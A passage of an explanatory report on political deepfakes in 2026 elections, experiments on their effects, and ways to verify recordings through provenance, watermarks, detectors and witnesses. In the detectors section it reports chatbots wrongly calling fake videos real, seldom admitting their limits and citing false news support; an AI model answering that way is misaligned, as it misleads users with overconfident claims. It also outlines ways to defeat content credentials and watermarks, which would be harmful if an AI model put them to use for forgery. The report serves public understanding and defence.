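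Advertisers also spent more, on average, on unlabelled ads. In September these made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, or about $550,000 per ad compared with $350,000 for each labelled one. Their true share of the ads is probably higher than 69%, because the Wesleyan group finds some of its ads by searching for the labels.

The least conspicuous example in Solender's report comes from a congressional race in Kentucky, where an ad used several deepfakes of the Democrat Zach Dembo. In one, he just stares into the camera. Common sense doesn't help viewers spot this fake, because nothing unlikely happens in it. Dembo complained that he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance.

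### The Talarico ads

Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. Paxton, who had won the Republican nomination, released an ad in which Talarico sits at a desk and says that God was non-binary and created six genders. Dale Leal found the voice and image realistic enough but the scene implausible. Talarico starts writing with a pen and ends up drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. A notice about AI appears after 20 seconds, so people who scroll past sooner don't see it.

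Reports disagree about whether Talarico said the words in the ad. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal says it quotes remarks Talarico did make. In the most detailed account, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, Walker (2026) reports that the ad combined real remarks about sex, God and Christianity, changed some of the wording and sometimes dropped the context. A viewer who wondered whether Talarico would say such things could have searched for them and found something similar.

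Spotting this kind of fake therefore gives limited protection. Viewers can tell from the crayons that nobody filmed the scene, but not whether Talarico holds the views. They may conclude that the ad exaggerates something true, and they would be partly right. Another group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads showing a lifelike Talarico in invented situations. In one that PolitiFact describes, he calls Jesus a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him.

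It is hard to say how many Texans saw any of this. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts ad spending in the race at over $112 million between September 8 and 27. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of it, and Paxton paid for almost none, apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with his party. Much of the audience for his Bible ad probably came from people sharing it and journalists writing about it.

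Talarico also showed the attacks to voters himself. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026), a Washington Post story, describes a reply in which he walks among television sets playing the Republican ads and denies their claims. Another of his ads includes the line "Made by humans, not AI." His campaign had some reason to think this would work. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC Foundation, which has ties to the association of US political consultants, about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, with or without a notice. But people can disapprove of an ad and still think less of its target.

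Talarico won, so the ads didn't lose him the seat, but they may have lost or won him some votes. His victory is therefore not enough to support the title of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Javaid reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The party that paid for about 90% of the AI ads did badly, but midterm voters had many other concerns, so its losses don't show whether the ads worked.

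### Experiments on reputation and votes

Experiments can measure a fake's effect because the researchers decide who sees it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021, before their test of the three Pelosi speeches. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part over about a week. Some saw a genuine address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration.

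Both statements were far out of character, and people in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches. But they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician, and hardly changed among opponents, whose ratings were already near the minimum. Americans who saw the clip didn't become more favourable to the riot.

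These averages don't prove that viewers who disbelieved the clip thought less of the politician. If three in ten viewers believed it and lowered their rating by one point, the average would fall by 0.3 points even if the other seven didn't change theirs. Two other results make it less likely that belief explains all the damage. A fact-check shown straight after the video lowered belief in it further but did not repair the politician's reputation. In the United States, seeing the clip twice increased the damage without making the clip more believable. If belief were the whole cause, the damage should have shrunk after the fact-check and stayed the same after the second viewing.

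A general lesson in spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, though in the experiment no news coverage or further attacks followed the video. The fakes were also crude by today's standards, with actors' voices and small visual glitches.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment that is a better test of plausible fakes. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with public tools. They wanted stories that were damaging but could have happened. One was about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and one was about Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of 443 participants saw one false story, as text, audio or video, between two true ones.

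The recordings planted more false memories than text did. The share of participants who said they remembered the invented event was 6% for text, 14% for the free audio and video fakes, and 25% for a better video made with a paid service. The paid video lowered people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio alone lowered it by 31%, but no version of the McDonald story had any effect. The deepfakes were not consistently more damaging than the same claims in writing, as the work of Barari and colleagues would suggest.

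When the researchers asked afterwards which stories were false, 76% to 78% of participants identified the fake, and 33% also called a true story fake. A hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 33% give a d′ of about 1.18, close to that of the forum r/RealOrAI. Most people could pick out even a plausible fake story once the question had made them suspicious. But they had given their voting intentions before that question, just as real voters would choose without being asked it.

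The Irish study tested one fake at a time and used a hypothetical vote, so its results can't predict an election. Still, the two experiments suggest that timing matters. If the damage fades within a week, a clip released in September would have little effect by November unless a campaign kept repeating it, as campaigns do with television ads. A clip released two days before the vote would still have its full effect on polling day, and a fact-check might correct people's beliefs without restoring their opinion of the candidate.

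### Why no case proves a changed result

To know whether a fake changed a result, we would have to know how people would have voted without it. People cite the Slovak election most often, because Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by only about five percentage points, 18% to 23%. If the recording kept Šimečka out of first place by making supporters stay at home or choose a smaller party, it must have driven away more than a fifth of his likely voters in two days. If they all switched to Fico, about half as many would have been enough. Neither is impossible, but the experiments give no reason to expect so large an effect from one clip, and many other things happened in the last week of the campaign.

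The other three results were not close enough to raise much doubt about who won. Biden and Connolly each took more than 60% of the vote, and Macri's party finished about 14 points behind the winner. A smaller effect could still have mattered in Buenos Aires, where parties won seats in proportion to their votes.

Opinion polls are too imprecise to settle whether a fake changed an election result. With two polls of 1,000 people each, one before a fake and one after, a candidate's share has to move by more than four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift, which can decide an election, each poll would need about 157,000 people. If a fake appears the night before the vote, there is no time to run the second poll.

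Claims that fakes had no effect have the same problem. The Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, mentions the Biden call and Russian operations among the uses of AI in 2024 and concludes that such threats did not affect the outcome of US elections. VICE (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. These judgements are reasonable, given how few deceptive fakes people found and how wide most margins were, but the lack of evidence means little because nobody could have measured a small effect. Knowing who won doesn't help much either. NPR notes that Suharto's son-in-law became president of Indonesia soon after the Golkar video, but he might well have won without it.

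The Biden call was a missed opportunity to measure how a fake affects turnout. US states record who votes, so a researcher with the list of numbers called could have compared turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who didn't. Campaigns could run a similar test by showing an ad in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, but a forger is unlikely to publish the results.

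### The fakes missing from every list

All the evidence from elections comes from fakes that somebody noticed. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz says the group catches obvious deepfakes but will "miss less obvious uses of AI". His example of an obvious one is an ad in Maine that shows a Republican holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. Other lists have the same weakness and are also short. Brookings, a US think tank, found that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A list from Purdue University, which also included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. Brookings says even this is nowhere near representative.

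Wack and colleagues took the 70 fakes they sorted from the Purdue database, so their finding that 22% were realistic depends on how often people notice each kind. The table shows what the true share of realistic fakes would be if people recorded 80% of the unrealistic ones but a smaller share of the realistic ones.

| Share of realistic fakes that people record | Realistic fakes among all fakes |
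|---|---|
| 80% | 22% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 10% | 69% |

The percentages in the left column are guesses, and the true figure is unknown. But the reported 22% is compatible with most political fakes being realistic. Similarly, the four eve-of-vote cases do not show that people expose realistic fakes within a day, because a fake that fooled everyone would not be in the table.

A fake that could sway a large election would probably be noticed, because it would have to reach many people, usually including the person shown, who knows whether it is true and has a strong reason to object. A damaging fake of a Senate candidate is unlikely to circulate for weeks without a complaint. It is easier to imagine one going unnoticed in a private messaging group or a county council race, where no journalist is watching.

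The targets of darkfakes complain about them, but a candidate shown in a glowfake has no reason to. If a supporter invents a short video of a candidate comforting a patient in a hospital corridor, the candidate's staff may not know that it is false, or may prefer not to ask. Opponents would have to show that the visit never happened, which is much harder than it was for Connolly to say that she was still in the race.

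## What people can check instead

When a recording has no visible flaw and shows nothing unlikely, a viewer can still check where the file came from and who else knows about the event. Finding the original file or reaching someone who was there usually shows whether the recording is genuine. Labels, signatures, watermarks and automatic detectors can often show that AI made a file, but they rarely show that a recording is genuine, and in tests from 2026 they missed a large share of fakes.

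Suppose a check finds a mark on half of all fakes and on no real recordings. Finding the mark then proves that a recording is fake, but not finding it only halves the odds that the recording is fake.

### The earliest upload

An editor would usually start by running a reverse image search (a search for matching pictures) on the photograph, or on still frames from the video, to find the oldest copy. The editor can then ask whoever posted that copy how they got it and whether they will send the original file.

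An older copy can show that a picture is fake or mislabelled. If a picture of a flood was already online last year, it doesn't show this morning's flood. If two copies differ in one detail, somebody altered one of them. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that somebody submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. The Chinese outlet Dazhong News reported that the photograph had been edited, and the original shows two parked vehicles that are missing from the edited version. An empty stretch of road looks ordinary, so common sense would not have exposed this fake.

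Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and could link 20 of them to an original photograph. This shows how seldom such proof is available. It is not a failure rate, because a scene that AI invented from scratch has no original to find.

Finding no older copy proves little, since a genuine video posted ten minutes ago has none either. Search engines also don't index private chats, so the oldest public copy may have been forwarded from one. Few members of r/RealOrAI traced the files they judged, although finding an original could settle the question for a whole thread.

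### Other footage and witnesses

The next step is to look for corroboration, such as a second video shot from a different place. Reposts of the same clip don't count, however many accounts share it. A forger can generate a second angle too, so a named witness whom an editor can call is better evidence than another anonymous clip. Other footage may also confirm that an event happened without confirming every detail of an image. For example, a White House account altered a photograph of a real protester in Minnesota.

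A lack of other footage counts for more at a bigger event, and a rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose one bystander in a hundred would post a video of a real event, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody else posts one is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each bystander:

| Bystanders | Chance of no other video if the event was real |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

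With 500 bystanders, silence is therefore strong evidence of a fake. With five, it is almost no evidence at all.

### The account and the platform's label

An account's age and earlier posts help to show whether its owner could have known about the event. The mayor's office almost certainly meant to publish a clip that appears on the mayor's own account, unless somebody broke into the account. Imitating an account's name and badge is easier than breaking into it, so it is safer to reach the account through the town's website. An unknown account is weak evidence either way, because most people who film something by chance are unknown.

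Platforms also label AI content. Creators can declare that they used AI, and platforms can add a label automatically when they find a mark that an AI tool left in the file. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic labels in September 2026. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and waited 24 hours.

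| Platform | AI-made uploads that received a label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

The platforms missed 23 of the 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried marks that software can read. Instagram and X labeled an OpenAI video, but TikTok and YouTube did not. Only one of seven uploads from the generator Kling AI received a label.

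Platforms do worse with posts that real users upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "war" and "flood" and examined 400 of the results. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. Across the whole sample, which also included posts about AI, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some labels are also hard to see. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels appeared only in the post's description.

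A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is real. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that wasn't labelled. Labels may become more common, because EU law has required AI companies to put machine-readable marks on their output since August 2026, with a grace period until December for tools already on the market. But the law doesn't require people who post for personal reasons to disclose deepfakes.

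It is unclear how often platforms label real recordings as AI, because the upload test used only AI-made files. Of the 500 posts the researchers examined, five had an AI label although the experts found no clear sign of AI. The platforms may have caught fakes that the experts missed, or they may have mislabeled real posts. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its detection system added, which helps both people with genuine videos and forgers.

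### Giving creators credit for disclosure

A plain AI label doesn't distinguish a photograph with a small repair from an invented scene. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a more detailed disclosure in a mock social media feed. Creators record which AI techniques they used, why, and which part of the picture changed. Viewers can open this record and compare it with an automatic detector's result. Each creator's profile also shows how many AI posts they have disclosed, so honest creators should build a reputation over time.

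Fifteen American creators each prepared three posts about the war between the United States and Iran. Fifteen American viewers then each judged nine posts, of which three had fully AI-generated images, three had photographs partly altered with AI, and three had untouched photographs.

In 26 of the 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure (4 or 5 out of 5) but had little trust that the image was authentic (1 or 2). After the session, they rated the credibility of one example of each kind, giving averages of 1.53 for the fully generated image, 2.33 for the partly generated one and 4.27 for the photograph. One viewer wrote, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", even if the publisher discloses it. This reaction is sensible, because being honest about inventing a scene gives no reason to think that it happened.

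The credits were more useful for judging the person who posted. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said the information on a creator's profile affected how much they trusted the post. But a good record is easy to fake. LeeYouk points out that a creator could gain trust by admitting to removing a small object from a picture that was in fact entirely AI-generated.

Creators also made mistakes even when they had no reason to lie. When they had to describe a fully generated airstrike, nine of the 15 chose "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup". Three creators attached links to AI chats that had nothing to do with the picture.

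The detector was another weak point. In LeeYouk's own test, it caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of edited ones. Yet 12 of the 15 viewers thought the system could identify AI content accurately. LeeYouk had chosen only AI images that the detector flagged, so the viewers never saw it miss a fake. The experiment also had no group that saw plain labels, so it can't show whether credits work better than labels.

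### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishes the standard. It works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and puts the code in the record. If somebody changes the protected contents, the code no longer matches.
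3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A checking program calculates the code again, verifies the signature and displays the record.

A valid credential from an AI generator is strong evidence that AI made the file. One from a camera is evidence that the file came from that camera, but not that the scene was what it seemed to be. A camera would also sign a photograph of actors, or of a fake on a computer screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that how much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

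The signature itself can also fail. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the security of the system and found several ways to mislead a checker:

- A photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid.
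- An attacker can replace the official timestamp without breaking the signature.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, so the researchers could insert a false one.
- A signed image from the office of Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet. Microsoft helped found C2PA, and Young and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too recommend showing the public only results that meet a high standard of certainty.

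Most viewers will find no credential. Darapaneni and colleagues date the first consumer camera with credentials to October 2023, and the feature is still reaching phones. In May 2026 Google was about to extend it to video on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Screenshots and most uploads also remove credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still find.

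### SynthID

The marks that survived were probably mostly SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. It is part of the picture itself and not a record attached to the file, so a screenshot can preserve it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works:

1. After an AI generator has made a picture, a program called an encoder changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see.
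2. A matching program, the decoder, examines any picture and scores how strongly it seems to contain the pattern. It doesn't need the unmarked version for comparison.
3. The system compares the score with those of pictures known to have or lack the watermark. It then answers yes or no, or gives no answer if the score is unclear.

Gowal and colleagues, who built the system, tested a version for partner companies on 10,000 images. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. The decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of marked images after everyday changes such as added noise or altered colours, and in 99.72% after the harshest versions of these changes. But these changes were not deliberate attacks, and the researchers say perfect security is impossible.

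The SynthID watermark is now common. Google said in May that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI began adding it to its images the same month and to supported audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can ask Google's Gemini app to look for the watermark, or upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's checking page.

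If the checker finds a watermark, an AI tool almost certainly processed the file, but the event it shows may still be real. Someone may have used AI only to sharpen a blurred photograph. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. A politician's ally could run a genuine, damaging picture through an AI editor, make a trivial change, and point to the watermark as proof that the picture is fake.

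Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. OpenAI's checker looks only for the marks that OpenAI uses. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that a negative result doesn't rule out another company's model, or even OpenAI's own. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that forgers can avoid watermarks by running an open-source generator on their own computers.

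A missing signature doesn't show whether a file is fake. A forger may have removed the AI record, a platform may have removed the camera's record, or the file may never have had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that forgers will keep removing AI records as long as nobody suspects files without them, but people can't reasonably suspect such files until nearly all genuine media carry records too. Widespread signing would also make it easier to deny real recordings that are unsigned.

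### Detectors and chatbots

Automatic detectors look for statistical traces of AI in the file itself, so they don't need the forger's cooperation. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and AI models on their 600 fakes and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The last column below is calculated by applying the error rates from that test to a feed where one image in ten is fake.

| Type of tool | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged image is fake |
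|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors (average) | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Six AI models specialised in forensics (average) | 39% | 18% | 19% |
| Eight general AI models (average) | 52% | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% | 81% |

All ten image detectors did worse on Yu and colleagues' collection than in earlier tests. One had averaged 95% on eight other image collections, counting fakes and real pictures equally, but scored 61% on this one. Scores on all fakes in circulation may be lower still, since the researchers could include only fakes that somebody had already exposed.

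Using several detection tools helps less than you might expect, because they tend to miss the same fake pictures. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the tools labeled the picture real.

General AI models did better partly because they can use information outside the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes both as whole posts and as cropped pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% when given the whole post and 34% when given only the picture. Captions and visible watermarks probably made the difference. The models can also use information about famous events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information wouldn't help them judge a picture of a small town's mayor.

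In a test for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chatbots were much worse at identifying AI video when it had no visible watermark. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos of false news stories, then removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They asked three chatbots whether each video was real and, separately, whether AI had generated it. Grok failed to identify the video as AI in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks left on, the failure rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero, respectively.

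The chatbots' answers seldom included a warning that they couldn't identify fake videos, and some cited false support for the fake. Given a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both described the incident as consistent with, or confirmed by, news sources. Chomnalez and Marchl tested no real videos, so their figures don't measure how often the chatbots would call real footage fake. When they asked Google about Gemini's failures, the company said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI.

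Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources and compare them. A chatbot can help people find those sources, as long as they open them.

### Asking other people, and training them

Strangers can pool what they notice in a file, as members of r/RealOrAI do, but this doesn't help when the file has no flaws to notice. Asking someone who knows the place or the speaker is more useful.

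Some lessons make people better at spotting fakes, but a lesson is more useful if the skill carries over to other generators. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* used faces from three generative adversarial networks (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD), the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and GPT-5. Some people learned the typical flaws of one generator, and others had a more general lesson. The lessons about one generator helped more. Faces from newer generators were not always harder to spot.

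This suggests that training on one generator only partly helps people spot fakes from another. If all generators made the same mistakes, a lesson about one of them should have had little advantage over a general lesson. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* also warns that cues learned from older face generators may not work on newer ones. The evidence is indirect, though. A direct test would be to train people on faces from one generator and then test them on faces from a later one.

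Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, people who took the test again improved only a little.

### A mayor announces a school closure

Suppose a parent in a town where the council runs the schools sees a short clip on Instagram on a Sunday evening. In it, the mayor says a burst pipe will keep the primary school closed on Monday. The face and voice match the mayor's, and the story is plausible. The account that posted the clip is named after the town but doesn't belong to the council.

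The table shows how the odds change with each check. The parent starts by assuming that one such clip in ten is fake. She also assumes that the council would already have posted four out of five real closures on its website, and that half of fakes would show an AI label or watermark. For the AI model, she uses Gemini's error rates from the test by Yu and colleagues.

| Check | Result | Odds of a fake multiplied by | Chance that the clip is fake |
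|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| Earliest upload and council website | No earlier copy, no notice | 5 | 36% |
| Other footage | None, as expected for a clip filmed in an office | 1 | 36% |
| Label, credentials and watermark | Nothing found | 0.5 | 22% |
| AI model | "Real" | 0.41 | 10% |

After all these checks, her estimate is back where it started, and she is undecided. Starting with a different estimate wouldn't help. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who examined the Pentagon picture, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. If she had started at 50%, she would also have finished at about 50%.

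The calculation probably overstates how useful the technical checks are. Gemini's error rates come from still images, many of well-known events, and a fake without a watermark may also be harder for an AI model to detect.

Then she rings the head teacher, who would almost certainly know if the school were closing. The head has heard nothing about a burst pipe and is expecting the children at half past eight. She learns more from this call than from all the software. If the head's answer is 200 times as likely when the clip is fake as when it is real, the chance of a fake rises from 10% to 96%, and she now judges the clip fake.

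If the head had confirmed the closure, the parent could have acted on it without knowing whether the clip was genuine, since the mayor's office might have used AI to make a real announcement. If nobody had answered, she still wouldn't have known whether the closure was real. She could have arranged a babysitter anyway and checked again in the morning, which would do little harm if the clip turned out to be fake.

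### When nobody else was there

Now suppose a local reporter receives an anonymous audio recording in which the mayor tells a property developer by phone that she will close the school for good and sell him the land. The head teacher knows nothing about it, but wouldn't know even if the call were real, so asking the head doesn't make the recording more or less likely to be genuine. The lack of other footage or a notice on the council's website doesn't help either, because nobody would expect a real call to produce them.

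The reporter thinks that three in ten such recordings are fake. Finding no watermark halves the odds of a fake. The mayor denies that the conversation took place. If an innocent mayor is twice as likely to deny it as a guilty one, her denial doubles the odds, which brings the chance of a fake back to 30%. The developer could say whether the call took place, but he has as much reason to lie as she does.

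If an assistant was in the mayor's office during the call, the reporter can ask the assistant what the mayor said, and the answer will be more credible if the assistant no longer works for her. Without a witness, the reporter can only look for traces that the conversation should have left, such as a record of the call or a valuation of the land. Phone records that show no call between the two on the day in question would be good evidence of a fake, but records that do show one would prove only that they spoke, not what they said.

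## Forecasting detection when plausible fakes are common

The reporter with the anonymous phone call could learn little from the recording, and more people will be in that position as fakes become flawless and believable. People who have only the recording to go on will probably judge it correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A sensible viewer would then almost ignore how it looks or sounds and stick with what they already believed, so a politician's supporters and opponents could reach opposite verdicts on the same clip. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, mainly because they disagree about how much people already judge recordings by who published them.

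### Adding up the cues

Suppose a viewer forms two impressions of a recording, one of how flawed it looks and one of how unlikely its content is. Each impression has its own d′. Suppose too that the impressions are independent, meaning that a fake with visible flaws is no more likely than a clean one to show something odd, and that the same goes for real recordings. The best d′ the viewer can reach by using both is:

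combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

To reach it, the viewer multiplies each impression by its d′ and adds the results, so the more useful cue gets more weight. On average, this total is d₁² + d₂² higher for fakes than for real recordings, with a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

The forecast rests on three assumptions:

- Artifacts have a d′ of 0.2. Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* scored 0.09, but the viewers whom Shi and colleagues tested on clips from Veo 3.1 scored about 0.85, so this assumes that video generators will improve a good deal further.
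- Implausibility has a d′ of 1.0. In the Pelosi experiment, 39% of viewers questioned the implausible fakes and 11% questioned the plausible one. The gap between z(39%) and z(11%) is 0.95, which makes 1.0 a reasonable guess.
- Half of the recordings are fake, and the viewer doesn't lean towards either answer.

With these numbers the combined d′ is √(0.04 + 1), or about 1.02, and the viewer judges about 70% of recordings correctly. If forgers show only believable events, the d′ for implausibility is zero, so the combined d′ falls to 0.2 and accuracy to about 54%.

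Viewers would have to change their habits to do even that well. Someone who kept relying mainly on implausibility, in the proportion that used to work best, would get about 51%. Giving artifacts too much weight also lowers accuracy. While implausibility still works, a viewer who weighs both cues equally gets 66%, compared with 69% for one who ignores artifacts. The people who rejected half of the real receipts because of creases and crooked print may have made this mistake.

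The cues probably aren't independent, since an odd message seems to make people look harder for flaws, as in the Pelosi experiment. If so, people will also notice fewer flaws when the message is plausible, and 54% is too optimistic. But some people will keep making absurd fakes, so 54% applies only to the believable ones, not to everything a person encounters.

The calculation also leaves out source cues. Nobody seems to have measured their d′ in an ordinary feed, so the table uses three assumed values and holds the d′ for artifacts at 0.2.

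| Assumed d′ for the source | Accuracy when implausibility works (1.0) | Accuracy when it doesn't (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an anonymous recording) | 70% | 54% |
| 0.5 (a vaguely familiar account) | 71% | 61% |
| 1.5 (an outlet the viewer knows well) | 82% | 78% |

In this table, believable fakes reduce viewers' accuracy by 16 percentage points when there is no source to judge, but by only four when the source is very informative. Much of the disagreement about the future of recordings is about how informative sources usually are in ordinary life.

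### When the recording stops mattering

As before, the best cut-off is ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′, where p is now the share of such recordings that the viewer believes are fake. If p is 20% and d′ is 1.27, as it was for r/RealOrAI, the best cut-off is about 1.1 standard deviations from neutral, towards "real". A viewer who looked carefully and used that cut-off would be right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who believed everything.

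At a d′ of 0.2 the best cut-off is about 6.9. Fewer than one fake in 200 billion would seem suspicious enough to cross it, so the viewer should call everything real. If the same viewer thought that 80% of such recordings were fake, the cut-off would be equally far in the other direction, and they should call everything fake. In both cases, the viewer's prior belief about how common fakes are determines the verdict.

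A recording can still change the mind of someone who was undecided. Suppose it seems strongly fake, two standard deviations from neutral. At a d′ of 1.27, that impression multiplies the odds of a fake by about 13, enough to change the verdict of anyone who had put the chance of a fake between 7% and 50%. At a d′ of 0.2, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 and changes the verdict only of people who had put the chance between 40% and 50%.

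A viewer who believes every recording is still right about four in five, but learns nothing from watching them. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* calls such beliefs "unsafe" even when they are true, because the viewer could easily have formed the same belief by watching a fake.

The cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a fake is four times as bad as rejecting a real recording, the best cut-off for a viewer with a p of 20% moves back to neutral. But the viewer would still be relying on an almost worthless impression, and would do better to phone someone to check.

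### Two voters and one recording

Suppose Ruth supports a governor and believes 80% of damaging recordings of the governor are fake. Omar opposes the governor and believes 20% are. Both get the same impression from each recording, and each uses the best cut-off for their own belief. The table shows how often they would disagree about whether a recording is fake.

| d′ | Recordings on which Ruth and Omar disagree |
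|---|---|
| 2.0 | 33% |
| 1.27 | 63% |
| 1.02 | 77% |
| 0.2 | Nearly all |

Ruth and Omar disagree because they started with different beliefs and the recording is too weak as evidence to make them agree. Both considered it and reasoned soundly. A viewer could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still look like a stubborn partisan, and a course on spotting fakes wouldn't help. Ruth and Omar need evidence from someone they both trust, or a witness.

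Experiments so far give only weak support for such a split. The Pelosi experiment found no clear difference between the parties, and in the American experiments on false denials even opponents softened a little toward the politician. The replies to the two Sudanese recordings fit the calculation better, but they came from people who had chosen to comment.

### Less information in each video

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, expects videos to become weaker evidence. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust video partly because it used to be slow and expensive to fake. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about something if it changes the probability of that thing.

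Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mayor takes bribes. If she does, a video of it turns up half the time. If she doesn't, a fake turns up one time in 1,000. Seeing a video then raises the chance that she takes bribes from 10% to 98%. If fakes become so easy to make that they turn up for one in ten innocent mayors, the same video raises the chance only to 36%. Skyrms measures the video's information as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. By that measure, it falls from 3.3 bits to 1.8.

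When plausible fakes are common, a video is still evidence, but it is no longer conclusive. It loses the same weight whether or not it is genuine, so other people's forgeries make an honest witness's phone footage less convincing.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply that the threat may be negligible, because fakes become less effective as they become more common. They compare deepfakes to harmless snakes that copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes. The copying works only while the harmless snakes are fairly rare, because predators stop avoiding the stripes once most striped snakes are harmless. Similarly, if fakes became so common that people began to ignore recordings, forgers would have less reason to make them.

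The calculation above supports part of this. A viewer with a d′ of 0.2 believes everything until p passes 50% and nothing afterwards, so forging is worthwhile only up to about that point. But a balance in which half of all damaging videos are fake would be bad for anyone who needed to be believed. A forger who can make a video in a minute for almost no money also has little reason to stop, even if few of the videos are believed. Cavedon-Taylor compares this to internet trolling. Somebody in 1994 might have predicted that trolling would fade as people learned to ignore it, but trolls found new methods, and trolling became more varied and more extreme.

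### A lost check on what people say

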